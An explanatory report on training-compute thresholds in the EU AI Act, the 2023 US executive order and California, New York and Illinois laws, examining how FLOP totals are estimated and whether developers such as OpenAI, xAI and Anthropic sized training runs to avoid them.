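# Whether training-compute thresholds in AI laws have changed how frontier models are trained

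## The thresholds, the duties they trigger and how training compute is counted

A training-compute threshold triggers legal duties for an artificial intelligence model once the computation used to train it passes a fixed amount. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, where each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set one ten times higher, at 10^26, and California, New York and Illinois have since put the higher figure into state law.

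Only companies with a great many specialised chips can reach either threshold, so the thresholds concern only a few developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. A developer could avoid the duties by training a little less, or by arranging the work so that no single total passes the threshold. It is hard to establish whether any has done so, because companies seldom publish their training plans and have many other reasons to keep a run small.

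FLOP measures the total number of operations performed, not the speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. Running at full speed for a week, it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, a single A100 would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25 operations.

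### Why legislators count operations

A regulator who wants to look at a model before its release needs a measure that exists before release. Capability tests have to wait for a trained model, and user numbers come later still. Training compute exists on paper before the first chip starts, because a company about to spend millions of dollars on thousands of chips has to plan how many it will use and for how long. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that is also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, suggest that a developer would typically know that a model will pass the threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins. (Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data.)

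Outsiders can also check the figure, because a cloud company that rents out chips can see how many a customer uses and for how long, without seeing the model's design or data. And since compute costs money, a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler put the cost of renting the chips at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. They assumed a price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100, the A100's successor, and admit this is optimistic. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark assumed $2 an hour, added 50% for bugs and cluster failures, and got $10.4 million and $104 million.

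Training compute is linked to risk through scaling laws, the measured regularities by which more compute lowers a model's prediction error. Lower error tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk, either because people misuse the model or because it pursues aims that its makers did not intend. Heim and Koessler concede that all three correlations are imperfect and that compute is therefore a very crude proxy for risk. They conclude that a threshold should work only as an initial filter, which picks out the few models that deserve attention and triggers notification and testing. The safeguards the developer must adopt would then depend on the test results. They compare this filter to the user threshold in the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

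They also count resistance to evasion among the advantages, because with a given design and training method, less compute makes a weaker model. A developer that shrinks its run to stay under the threshold gives up capability, and the resulting model is probably less dangerous too. If that is right, companies that compete on capability should rarely undersize their runs on purpose. But the argument assumes a fixed method, and developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. A developer with improved methods can match last year's best model with less compute than that model used. Erben and colleagues are also more worried about definitions, because each rule on what to count gives developers a reason to design systems that comply technically but defeat the rule's purpose. Lennart Heim co-wrote both studies, so the difference between them seems to reflect a year's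 experience of changing training methods more than a disagreement.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, records that OpenAI and Microsoft both suggested compute thresholds in May 2023. The first government to adopt one did so five months later.

### The instruments

Six instruments matter here, one of which never became law. The table gives their position in October 2026.

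| Instrument | Figure | Cost or revenue condition | Legal effect | Dates in force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | Presumption of systemic risk; provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Act from 1 August 2024; duties on general-purpose models from 2 August 2025 | In force |
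| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological-sequence data | None | Reports to the federal government on training plans, security and safety tests | 30 October 2023 to 20 January 2025 | President Trump revoked it |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26; 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Compute cost above $100 million; above $10 million for fine-tuning | Would have placed safety duties on developers of "covered models" | Never | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
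| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection; published safety framework for large developers | From 1 January 2026 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Close to California's, plus a disclosure statement that large developers file with the state | From 1 January 2027 | Law, not yet in effect |
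| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Close to California's, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | From January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Law, not yet in effect |

The EU AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", roughly one whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51(2) presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs to that class. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and may then argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on criteria such as its parameter count, training data and number of users, so a developer that stops at 9 × 10^24 FLOP avoids the presumption but could still face the same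 duties.

The number of models above the EU threshold has changed quickly. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model on the EU market whose developer had officially reported exceeding it, Inflection-2. Analysts believed a few others had also exceeded it, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The compute used to train leading models has been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate it rises from 10^25 to 10^26 in about twenty months. Erben and colleagues cite aggressive projections of hundreds of models above 10^25 by 2026 and advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26.

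Executive Order 14110 mainly required companies to give the government information. A company had to report planned or current training above the threshold, describe how it protected the model's weights (the trained parameters, which anyone who stole them could run), and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The order did not require companies to run those tests, but Heim and Koessler observe that having to report the results pushed companies to run them anyway, to avoid looking careless to a regulator. They knew of no model officially reported above 10^26 by July 2024, so the general threshold apparently covered no models in its first nine months.

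SB 1047 would have combined a compute threshold with a cost threshold. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the bill that reached the governor covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. Clark estimated that the two conditions described a run of almost exactly the same size. But the cost of 10^26 operations would have fallen every year as chips improved, and before long a developer could have passed the compute threshold for well under $100 million and stayed outside the law without changing its plans.

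The laws that California, New York and Illinois later enacted have no such price test. All three define a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The first version of New York's law, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, identified large developers by their spending on compute, which had to exceed $5 million on one frontier model and $100 million in all, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced those tests with California's revenue test. Illinois's governor signed that state's law on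 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026). Its main addition is the yearly audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes as the first such requirement in the United States.

The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* illustrates the duties a developer would avoid by staying under the 10^26 threshold. A company with less than $500 million in revenue must publish a short report with each new frontier model, listing details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and make no false statements about catastrophic risk. A larger company must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise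 its risk assessments at each release, and send the state a summary every three months of the risks of using its models internally. Penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Fines of that size are a weak incentive to train less when a training run costs around $100 million. Compliance also takes staff and can slow a release, and a prosecutor can later hold a company to a safety commitment it has published. Much of that burden falls on the company rather than the individual model, so a developer that already has one model above the threshold saves less by keeping the next one below it. The EU's duties apply to each model, go further and start at a tenth of the compute, so if developers have avoided any threshold, it is more likely to be the EU's 10^25.

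### Two ways to estimate training compute

Developers rarely announce a FLOP total. Analysts and regulators can work it out from the model or from the machines.

The calculation from the model needs two numbers. One is the count of active parameters, the adjustable values that the model uses for each piece of text it reads. The other is the number of tokens in the training data, a token being a word or part of a word. Then:

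training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. The model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training program then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, all active, on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24, FLOP. That is 60 per cent of the EU threshold and 6 per cent of the American one. The same model would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 at about 16.7 trillion tokens and the American threshold of 10^26 at about 167 trillion.

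Only active parameters count here, and many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their component networks. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 100 billion of them per token has the same count of 6 × 10^24. Developers can therefore make a model much larger without raising its count. They also have commercial reasons to do so, since such a model is cheaper to run than one of the same size that uses all its parameters for every token.

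The formula leaves out some of the computation that grows with the length of the texts in the training data, but the omission is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compared the formula's result of 3.8 × 10^25 operations with a detailed calculation's 4.06 × 10^25. A difference of six or seven per cent hardly matters for a model so far above the EU threshold, though it could matter for one within a few per cent of it.

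The calculation from the machines multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Chips are idle for much of a training run while data moves through memory or an earlier step finishes. Erben and colleagues give a typical utilisation range of 20 to 60 per cent. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format standard for training. At 40 per cent utilisation, two thousand of them would need 7.5 million seconds, or 87 days, to train the invented model. The total is again 2,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,500,000 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. An outsider who knew the chips and the dates but had to guess the utilisation could only place the total between 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

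A developer can apply the parameter formula to a plan before training starts, but an outsider needs the model's design and the size of its data, which companies treat as secrets. The hardware formula counts everything that ran on the chips, whatever the training method, and a cloud provider could confirm the result. But it can't be used to tell what the operations were for, which is a problem when a law counts only some activities. Laws and experts differ on which activities to count. The AI Act's recitals include synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, while Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent in the models they looked at. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates, so that a regulator can investigate where the two differ.

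### What avoidance would look like

A developer that wanted to avoid a threshold could cap its training run, split it, relocate it, or withhold the finished model. Each option would leave different evidence, and withholding the model would not change how it was trained.

Capping means making a training run smaller than planned to keep the model's total training compute below a threshold. The best evidence would be a document, or a statement by someone in a position to know, showing the larger plan and the reason for cutting it. Weaker evidence would be a total slightly below the threshold from a developer that had the chips and money to go further, especially if its earlier models had been growing steadily and its rivals' models still were. One such model proves little, since some totals will fall there by chance. If capping were common, there would be too many models just below the threshold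 and too few just above it.

Splitting divides the same amount of work so that no counted total passes the threshold. One company might train a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and hand it to a partner for another 5 × 10^24, or a developer might train a large model that it never releases and use the outputs to teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation. Evidence of splitting would be a chain of models, stages or contracts that passes the threshold only when added together, with a division of labour that makes little engineering sense. The lack of an engineering reason is hard to establish, because developers also distil models to get small ones that are cheap to run, and reuse base models because training a new one is expensive. Legislators have also blocked some of these routes. New York counts the developer's later modifications along with the original run, and its definition of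 a "person" includes a group acting in concert.

If a developer moved a training run to another country to avoid these laws, the sign would be a new training site that cheap power, available chips and subsidies don't explain. Under most of the laws, the developer would also have to give up its customers in the places they cover. New York's Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets all three state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. The EU's duties likewise apply to companies that place a model on the European market, wherever they trained it.

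A developer can give up a jurisdiction's customers by withholding, which means finishing the model but not offering it there. This is the easiest response to see, because it takes the form of a regional block, a licence that excludes some countries, or a launch that skips them. Withholding can be a real effect of a law, but the training run is as large as it would have been anyway, so the number of withheld models does not show whether anyone trained differently. Lobbying against a threshold and the paperwork that follows from crossing one do not show this either.

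Evidence against avoidance is strongest when a developer trains a model past a threshold while the duties apply or are clearly on their way, and publishes the compute figure or notifies the regulator. This rules out the possibility that the developer limited that model's compute to stay under that threshold, though it might still have kept another model small. The evidence is weaker when a run stays below the threshold but has a sufficient non-legal cause, such as too few chips, an exhausted budget or a method that needed less compute. The law may still have played a part, but anyone who claims that it did must point to something the other cause doesn't explain, such as chips left idle after a run stopped at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

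The timing of a training run also limits which thresholds could have influenced it. Erben and colleagues report that leading models usually train for two to four months, and planning comes before that. A run that ended before October 2023 cannot have been a response to the executive order. EU negotiators reached their agreement in December 2023, so a developer planning a model in 2024 could anticipate the 10^25 threshold a year or more before the duties began. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Between those dates, none of the instruments in the table had a 10^26 threshold in force. A developer that passed 10^26 in that period could anticipate such a duty but was not yet subject to one.

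## The 2023 US executive order: Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 before its repeal, GPT-5 after it

Executive Order 14110 was in force for just under fifteen months, and in that time no company released a model that outsiders believe exceeded its 10^26 threshold. xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, within six weeks of the repeal. Both companies must have planned these models, and probably did most of the training, while the order still applied. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which it had probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though the federal threshold was gone by then.

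### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports under the Defense Production Act. That 1950 law lets a president demand information from companies to study whether American industry can supply the country's defence.

The reporting duty applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. The order defined these as broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious security risk, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Each company had to report its training plans, security measures and red-team results, and who held the model weights.

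The order set the 10^26 figure in a separate paragraph, as a stopgap until the Secretary of Commerce chose her own technical conditions. That paragraph limits the reporting duty to "any model that was trained using" more than 10^26 operations, and on a literal reading the past tense covers only finished models. But a company that only intends to build a model has nothing finished to report, so the duty makes sense only if the figure also applies to planned models. The Commerce Department evidently read it this way, since it later asked companies about their plans. Still, a company that wanted to wait until its run had passed 10^26 before reporting could have cited the past tense in its defense.

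The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second to report its location and computing power, if the machines were in one data centre and connected by a fast network. About 100,000 H100s reach that speed in the 16-bit format. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would complete 10^26 operations in 29 days. A company with such a cluster that capped its training run at 9 × 10^25 operations would still have had to report the cluster, so the cap would have removed only part of its reporting duty.

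The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their chips for training runs above 10^26 operations. A foreign developer could presumably have avoided being reported by renting chips from a non-American company.

### The survey and the proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, issued a mandatory survey. The Secretary, Gina Raimondo, said at a Stanford University event that day that her department was using the Defense Production Act "to do a survey" of companies, according to Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI and Google will be required to notify the government about AI* (2024).

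BIS described the survey publicly only in September, when it proposed a permanent rule. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development of Advanced* (2024) dates the proposal's release to 9 September, and the full notice appeared in the Federal Register (2024) two days later. BIS wrote in the notice that it had surveyed companies it had identified as "developing or planning to develop" potential dual-use foundation models and had collected information from them. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, calls this a pilot survey.

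Under the proposed rule, a company would have had to email BIS every quarter if it planned a training run above 10^26 operations or a cluster above 10^20 operations a second within the next six months. BIS would then have sent it detailed questions, with 30 days to answer. A company that dropped below both thresholds would have had to keep confirming this for seven more quarters. The six-month horizon is long enough to cover most runs before they start, because leading models usually train for two to four months.

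The draft would also have made evasion harder. BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, from pre-training to fine-tuning, so a company could not easily have treated the stages of one model as separate small runs. The rule covered the foreign branches of American companies, so moving a run to one would not have removed the duty. A separately incorporated foreign subsidiary might have escaped it, since the definition mentions only branches. BIS also dropped the condition that a cluster's machines be in a single data centre, and required only that they share a network faster than 300 gigabits a second, up from 100 in the order.

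BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters at the time, all of them large technology companies. It added that 10^26 operations was more than the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use". The lower bound of zero is odd, given that BIS had already collected survey answers, but the estimate covers only companies already above a threshold, and several more could have been planning to cross one. The range also combines models with clusters, so it doesn't show how many companies had a 10^26 model.

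The reporting burden was small. BIS expected all the new respondents together to spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports, which for 15 companies is about 333 hours each, or eight weeks of one employee's time. Heim and Koessler optimistically estimated that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million. No company would shrink a project of that size to save one employee eight weeks of work, although some may have disliked giving the government their red-team results and a description of their security.

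Companies that answered the survey by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not have to fear publicity, because the Defense Production Act forbids the government to publish such answers unless the President determines that withholding them would harm the national defence. BIS has not said how many companies answered, which ones did, or whether any reported a run above 10^26 operations, and no company appears to have published its own answers. The public knows little more than that BIS asked for information and received some. Under these rules, one would expect no public report of a run above 10^26 even if several companies had filed one.

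The comment period for the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024. BIS seems never to have issued a final version, and on 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on. According to Pistillo and colleagues, he did so through Order 14148, which cancelled many of his predecessor's orders at once. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but did not change the Defense Production Act, from which BIS had drawn its survey powers through an older order. A later administration could therefore revive the questions without a new law.

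### Whether anyone crossed the threshold before the repeal

Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, states that the 10^26 FLOP threshold "was never triggered before revocation" and that GPT-5, at an estimated 3 × 10^25 FLOP, remained below it. GPT-5 is not evidence for or against the first claim, because OpenAI released it almost seven months after the revocation. As far as outsiders can tell, no model released before the revocation exceeded the threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the training compute of published models, lists Grok 3 as the first model in its dataset above 10^26 FLOP, and xAI released it in February 2025, after the revocation. But the order covered ongoing and planned training, so a developer may have had to report a model that it released only after the revocation.

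OpenAI has not published a compute total for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI has better evidence about the machines than about the number of operations, and estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for between 90 and 165 days. The ends of each range are its 10th and 90th percentiles. With the hardware formula and 40 per cent utilisation, the low end gives

40,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

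and the high end, with 100,000 chips and 14.3 million seconds, gives 5.7 × 10^26. The middle of both ranges, 70,000 chips for about 127 days, comes to roughly 3 × 10^26. GPT-4.5 could still have stayed under the threshold if the cluster was small, the run short and the utilisation no better than 30 per cent, but it would have taken all of these together.

The same calculation works for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. If training had finished on the last day of that month, unrealistically leaving only hours before release, a 90-day run would have begun on 30 November 2024, and 51 of its days would have fallen before the repeal. A 165-day run would have begun in mid-September. So even on the least favourable assumptions, the order was in force for more than half of the time OpenAI spent training a model that it expected to pass 10^26.

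GPT-4.5 had probably also passed 10^26 operations by the day of the repeal. The smallest cluster in Epoch's range needs 72 days to complete that many, so OpenAI would have had to start training by 9 November. A 90-day run starting that day would have ended on 7 February, leaving at most three weeks for testing and launch. OpenAI is unlikely to have finished any later than that, and a larger cluster would have reached 10^26 sooner.

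There is less evidence about when Grok 3 was trained. If xAI trained it for at least two months, the lower end of the usual range, it must have started by the end of December 2024. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs only 29 days to reach 10^26 operations, so xAI could conceivably, if barely, have started after the repeal and still released the model in February. But assembling that much hardware takes planning, so xAI would have planned the run while the order was in force, even if it had not yet begun training.

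| Date | Event | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Order 14110 | – |
| 26 January 2024 | BIS issues its mandatory survey | – |
| 11 September 2024 | BIS's proposed rule appears in the Federal Register | – |
| 30 November 2024 at the latest | OpenAI begins training GPT-4.5, if the run took 90 days or more | – |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes the order | – |
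| February 2025 | xAI releases Grok 3 | Above 10^26 |
| February 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-4.5 | About 3 × 10^26, calculated from Epoch's hardware estimates |
| July 2025 | xAI releases Grok 4 | About 5 × 10^26 |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 | Less than GPT-4.5, perhaps 3 × 10^25 |

Two companies very probably had reportable runs or plans before 20 January 2025, but they may not have reported them. BIS sent its survey in January 2024, perhaps before either company had settled on these models, and its quarterly reporting never began. A company could therefore have had a 10^26 run in progress in the winter of 2024–25 with no current form on which to declare it. The claim that the threshold was "never triggered" is very unlikely to be true of the training, though it may turn out that no company filed a report.

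Donald Trump had campaigned on repealing the order, but the two companies probably didn't cross 10^26 only because they expected him to win. A run of 165 days would have started before the election of 5 November, and either company would have had to arrange its chips and buildings well before that. On the shortest estimates, OpenAI could have started after the election, so the dates alone don't rule out this motive. But the companies would have been gambling on an election to avoid a few hundred hours of confidential paperwork. Finishing the models early and holding them until the repeal would not have removed the duty either, because it applied to the training, not the release.

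OpenAI divided the GPT-4.5 run among several clusters. Amin Tootoonchian, its chief system architect, said the run needed more compute and "that compute was not available as part of one cluster", as quoted by Lockwood in *GPT 4.5*. Dividing the machines might have kept each site below the order's cluster threshold, which counted only machines in a single data centre. It could not have lowered the model's total, because the 10^26 test applied wherever the chips were. OpenAI was also short of chips. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said at the launch that the company was "out of GPUs", as *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports.

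### Why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute

In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI considers it very likely that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5, after the order's repeal, than GPT-4.5, before it. OpenAI has published neither total, and Epoch acknowledges that the exact numbers are uncertain. The paper describes GPT-5 as an exception in the GPT series, where each full generation had used around a hundred times the compute of the last. If OpenAI had been limiting its models to stay below the order's 10^26 threshold, it should have trained larger ones after the repeal.

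Epoch's explanation starts from what OpenAI could gain at each stage of training. Developers of large language models used to spend about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make post-training much more productive by training models to reason at length before answering. From then on, Epoch estimates, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and it took far less additional compute. If pre-training takes 100 units and post-training takes one, tripling post-training raises the total from 101 to 103, while tripling pre-training raises it to 301.

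The same methods let a developer cut a model's pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch's illustration, a model that had cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could now be matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. These figures are hypothetical; a footnote in the same article puts the cost of GPT-4.5 at somewhat under $500 million. If GPT-4.5 used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a tenfold cut gives about 3 × 10^25, the figure Longterm Wiki has for GPT-5. The tenfold ratio is a rough average across benchmarks, so this match is only weak evidence for the exact number.

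There is some direct evidence that reasoning training works this well. In an article written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on top of it. The extra training likely took less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The score rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. Part of this gain came from o1 spending longer on each question, which uses compute when people run the model rather than during training, so the comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the training. Still, Epoch is probably right that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have barely raised the scores.

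The new methods explain how OpenAI could match GPT-4.5 with a smaller model. Applying them to GPT-4.5 itself could have produced a still better model, but according to Epoch, OpenAI lacked the time and compute for the experiments. During reasoning training, a model has to work through a great many problems, and a larger model takes longer on each. Developers also have to collect good problems and test training recipes, all of which is slower and more expensive with a large new model.

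OpenAI was in a hurry because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at programming and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch's Josh You says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and regarded this as "a big disaster". By his account, the largest run OpenAI had attempted was a commercial disappointment, which would have given the company good reason to try something else next.

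Transformer gives more weight to the supply of chips. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP if OpenAI had kept to its old pattern. You estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that such a run would have taken at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for about three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments. The shortage convincingly explains why OpenAI didn't train a model several times larger than GPT-4.5. It can't fully explain why OpenAI trained a smaller one, since the company had already found enough chips for GPT-4.5. The rest of the explanation depends on the better returns from post-training and the release schedule. Transformer credits an Epoch analysis as a key source, so it doesn't independently confirm Epoch's account.

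Epoch puts OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the company was not economising on compute overall. Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably used more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. By Epoch's account, the order's threshold counted the combined compute for a model's own pre-training and post-training, so it would have excluded those experiments, along with related work such as generating synthetic data. If OpenAI used a larger model to write some of GPT-5's training data, which Epoch considers plausible, that compute would not have counted either.

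xAI provides a useful comparison, because it faced the same federal law and went the other way. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the old threshold, and RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) still treated it as the largest known model in September 2025. Epoch AI estimates the cost at $490 million. xAI had Colossus, a data centre in Memphis that Transformer describes as probably the only single site able to handle a 10^27 run, and it spent heavily on size. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force their way to a result". Neither company had a threshold to avoid, and the difference between them seems to come from their hardware and their research.

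If President Trump had left the order in place, OpenAI would have crossed the 10^26 threshold once, taken on the duty to report, and then trained its most important product, GPT-5, with about a third of that compute. An observer who knew only the compute totals might reasonably have called that a response to the law. Every other leading developer could have made the same change in training method in 2025, including those whose models were close to the EU's lower threshold.

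Epoch expected the dip to be temporary. It cites an estimate that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that starts at 1 per cent of pre-training compute matches pre-training after eight months, and tripling it from then on takes a lot of compute. Epoch therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5, though it said that shortages of good data and problems to train on could hold the total down.

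### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same month as Grok 3 and GPT-4.5. Commentators reported that the company did not consider it a 10^26 model, which may suggest that Anthropic had the threshold in mind. The remark seems to be available only second-hand, but it is consistent with company comments, cited by Epoch AI, that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. At Clark's price of $104 million for 10^26 operations, $35 million buys about 3.4 × 10^25, which matches Epoch's central estimate. Epoch's full range runs from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26.

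So Anthropic's remark is probably true, but it only places the model relative to 10^26 and doesn't explain the model's size. People in the industry also use "10^26 model" as shorthand for the generation after GPT-4, without referring to any law, and Anthropic may have meant only that its next big step was still to come. Epoch's estimate also doesn't fit well with a deliberate effort to stay under the threshold. A developer that wanted as much capability as possible without having to report would have stopped at about 9 × 10^25, and Epoch's central figure is little more than a third of that. Only the very top of Epoch's range comes near the threshold.

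The order had been repealed by the time Anthropic released the model, but Anthropic must have trained it at least partly while the order was in force. Its successors were probably larger. Epoch estimates Claude Opus 4's training compute at 1.5 × 10^26 but marks the estimate as speculative, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model may well have stayed below the 10^26 threshold. Anthropic's models provide weaker evidence than xAI's or OpenAI's that developers were willing to cross the threshold, and no positive evidence that anyone held back.

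### The AI Diffusion rule and the 2026 order

A week before it left office, the Biden administration used the 10^26 threshold again, this time for export controls. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) describe the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework as a set of requirements on "controlled models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The framework was intended to keep the United States and its allies ahead in AI, and its main requirement for developers was a licence to export the weights of such models. Kumar and Manning warned that the rule might make releasing the models it covered less attractive.

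The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule had little chance to change how models were trained. It was issued in January 2025, and companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Those four months are about as long as one large training run, not counting the planning that precedes it. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 were finished or nearly so when the rule appeared, and by the time developers were planning their next models that spring, the new president was already revoking his predecessor's AI policy. The rule also gave developers little reason to train less, because a company could keep its weights in American data centres and serve foreign customers from there without exporting them.

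The president issued Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Order 14110, but the part that concerns developers is voluntary. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a scheme for disclosing "covered frontier models" to the government before their public release. According to Defense One (2026), the order encourages companies to give the government access 30 days before release, where an earlier outline had asked for 90, and it forbids federal agencies to require a licence or advance clearance. Developers can decline to take part, so they don't need to train a smaller model to avoid the scheme.

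## California, New York and Illinois: the 10^26 threshold in state law

President Trump's revocation of Order 14110 ended the federal 10^26 threshold, but California State Senator Scott Wiener had already used the figure in SB 1047, which he introduced in February 2024, about three months after President Biden signed the order. That August, Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements* (2024) described 10^26 operations as more than training runs used at the time. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September, and California, New York and Illinois have since enacted milder laws that use the same number.

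Companies had the most reason to threaten to move or shrink their training during the fight over SB 1047, when the bill's opponents wanted to show how much harm it would do.

### SB 1047 and the warnings that companies would leave

SB 1047 would have required a developer to protect a covered model against theft and build a way to shut it down completely before the first training run, according to the text in AGORA's online collection of AI legislation (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). The developer would also have had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test the model for dangerous abilities and when it would shut the model down, then publish a redacted copy and send one to the Attorney General. Later duties included a yearly outside audit and a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable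 harm.

A developer would have had to work out before training whether its run would pass both the 10^26 and $100 million thresholds. The bill let developers estimate the cost themselves, as long as the estimate was reasonable and based on average cloud prices at the start of training. A company close to $100 million would therefore have had some room to choose an estimate that kept it outside the law. But no company could have planned several years of models around 10^26, because a state agency was to update that figure every year from 2027.

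The maximum fines also depended on compute. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 per cent for a later violation. At Clark's estimate of $104 million for 10^26 operations, those maximums would be about $10 million and $31 million. A smaller run would have carried a lower maximum fine, even above the threshold.

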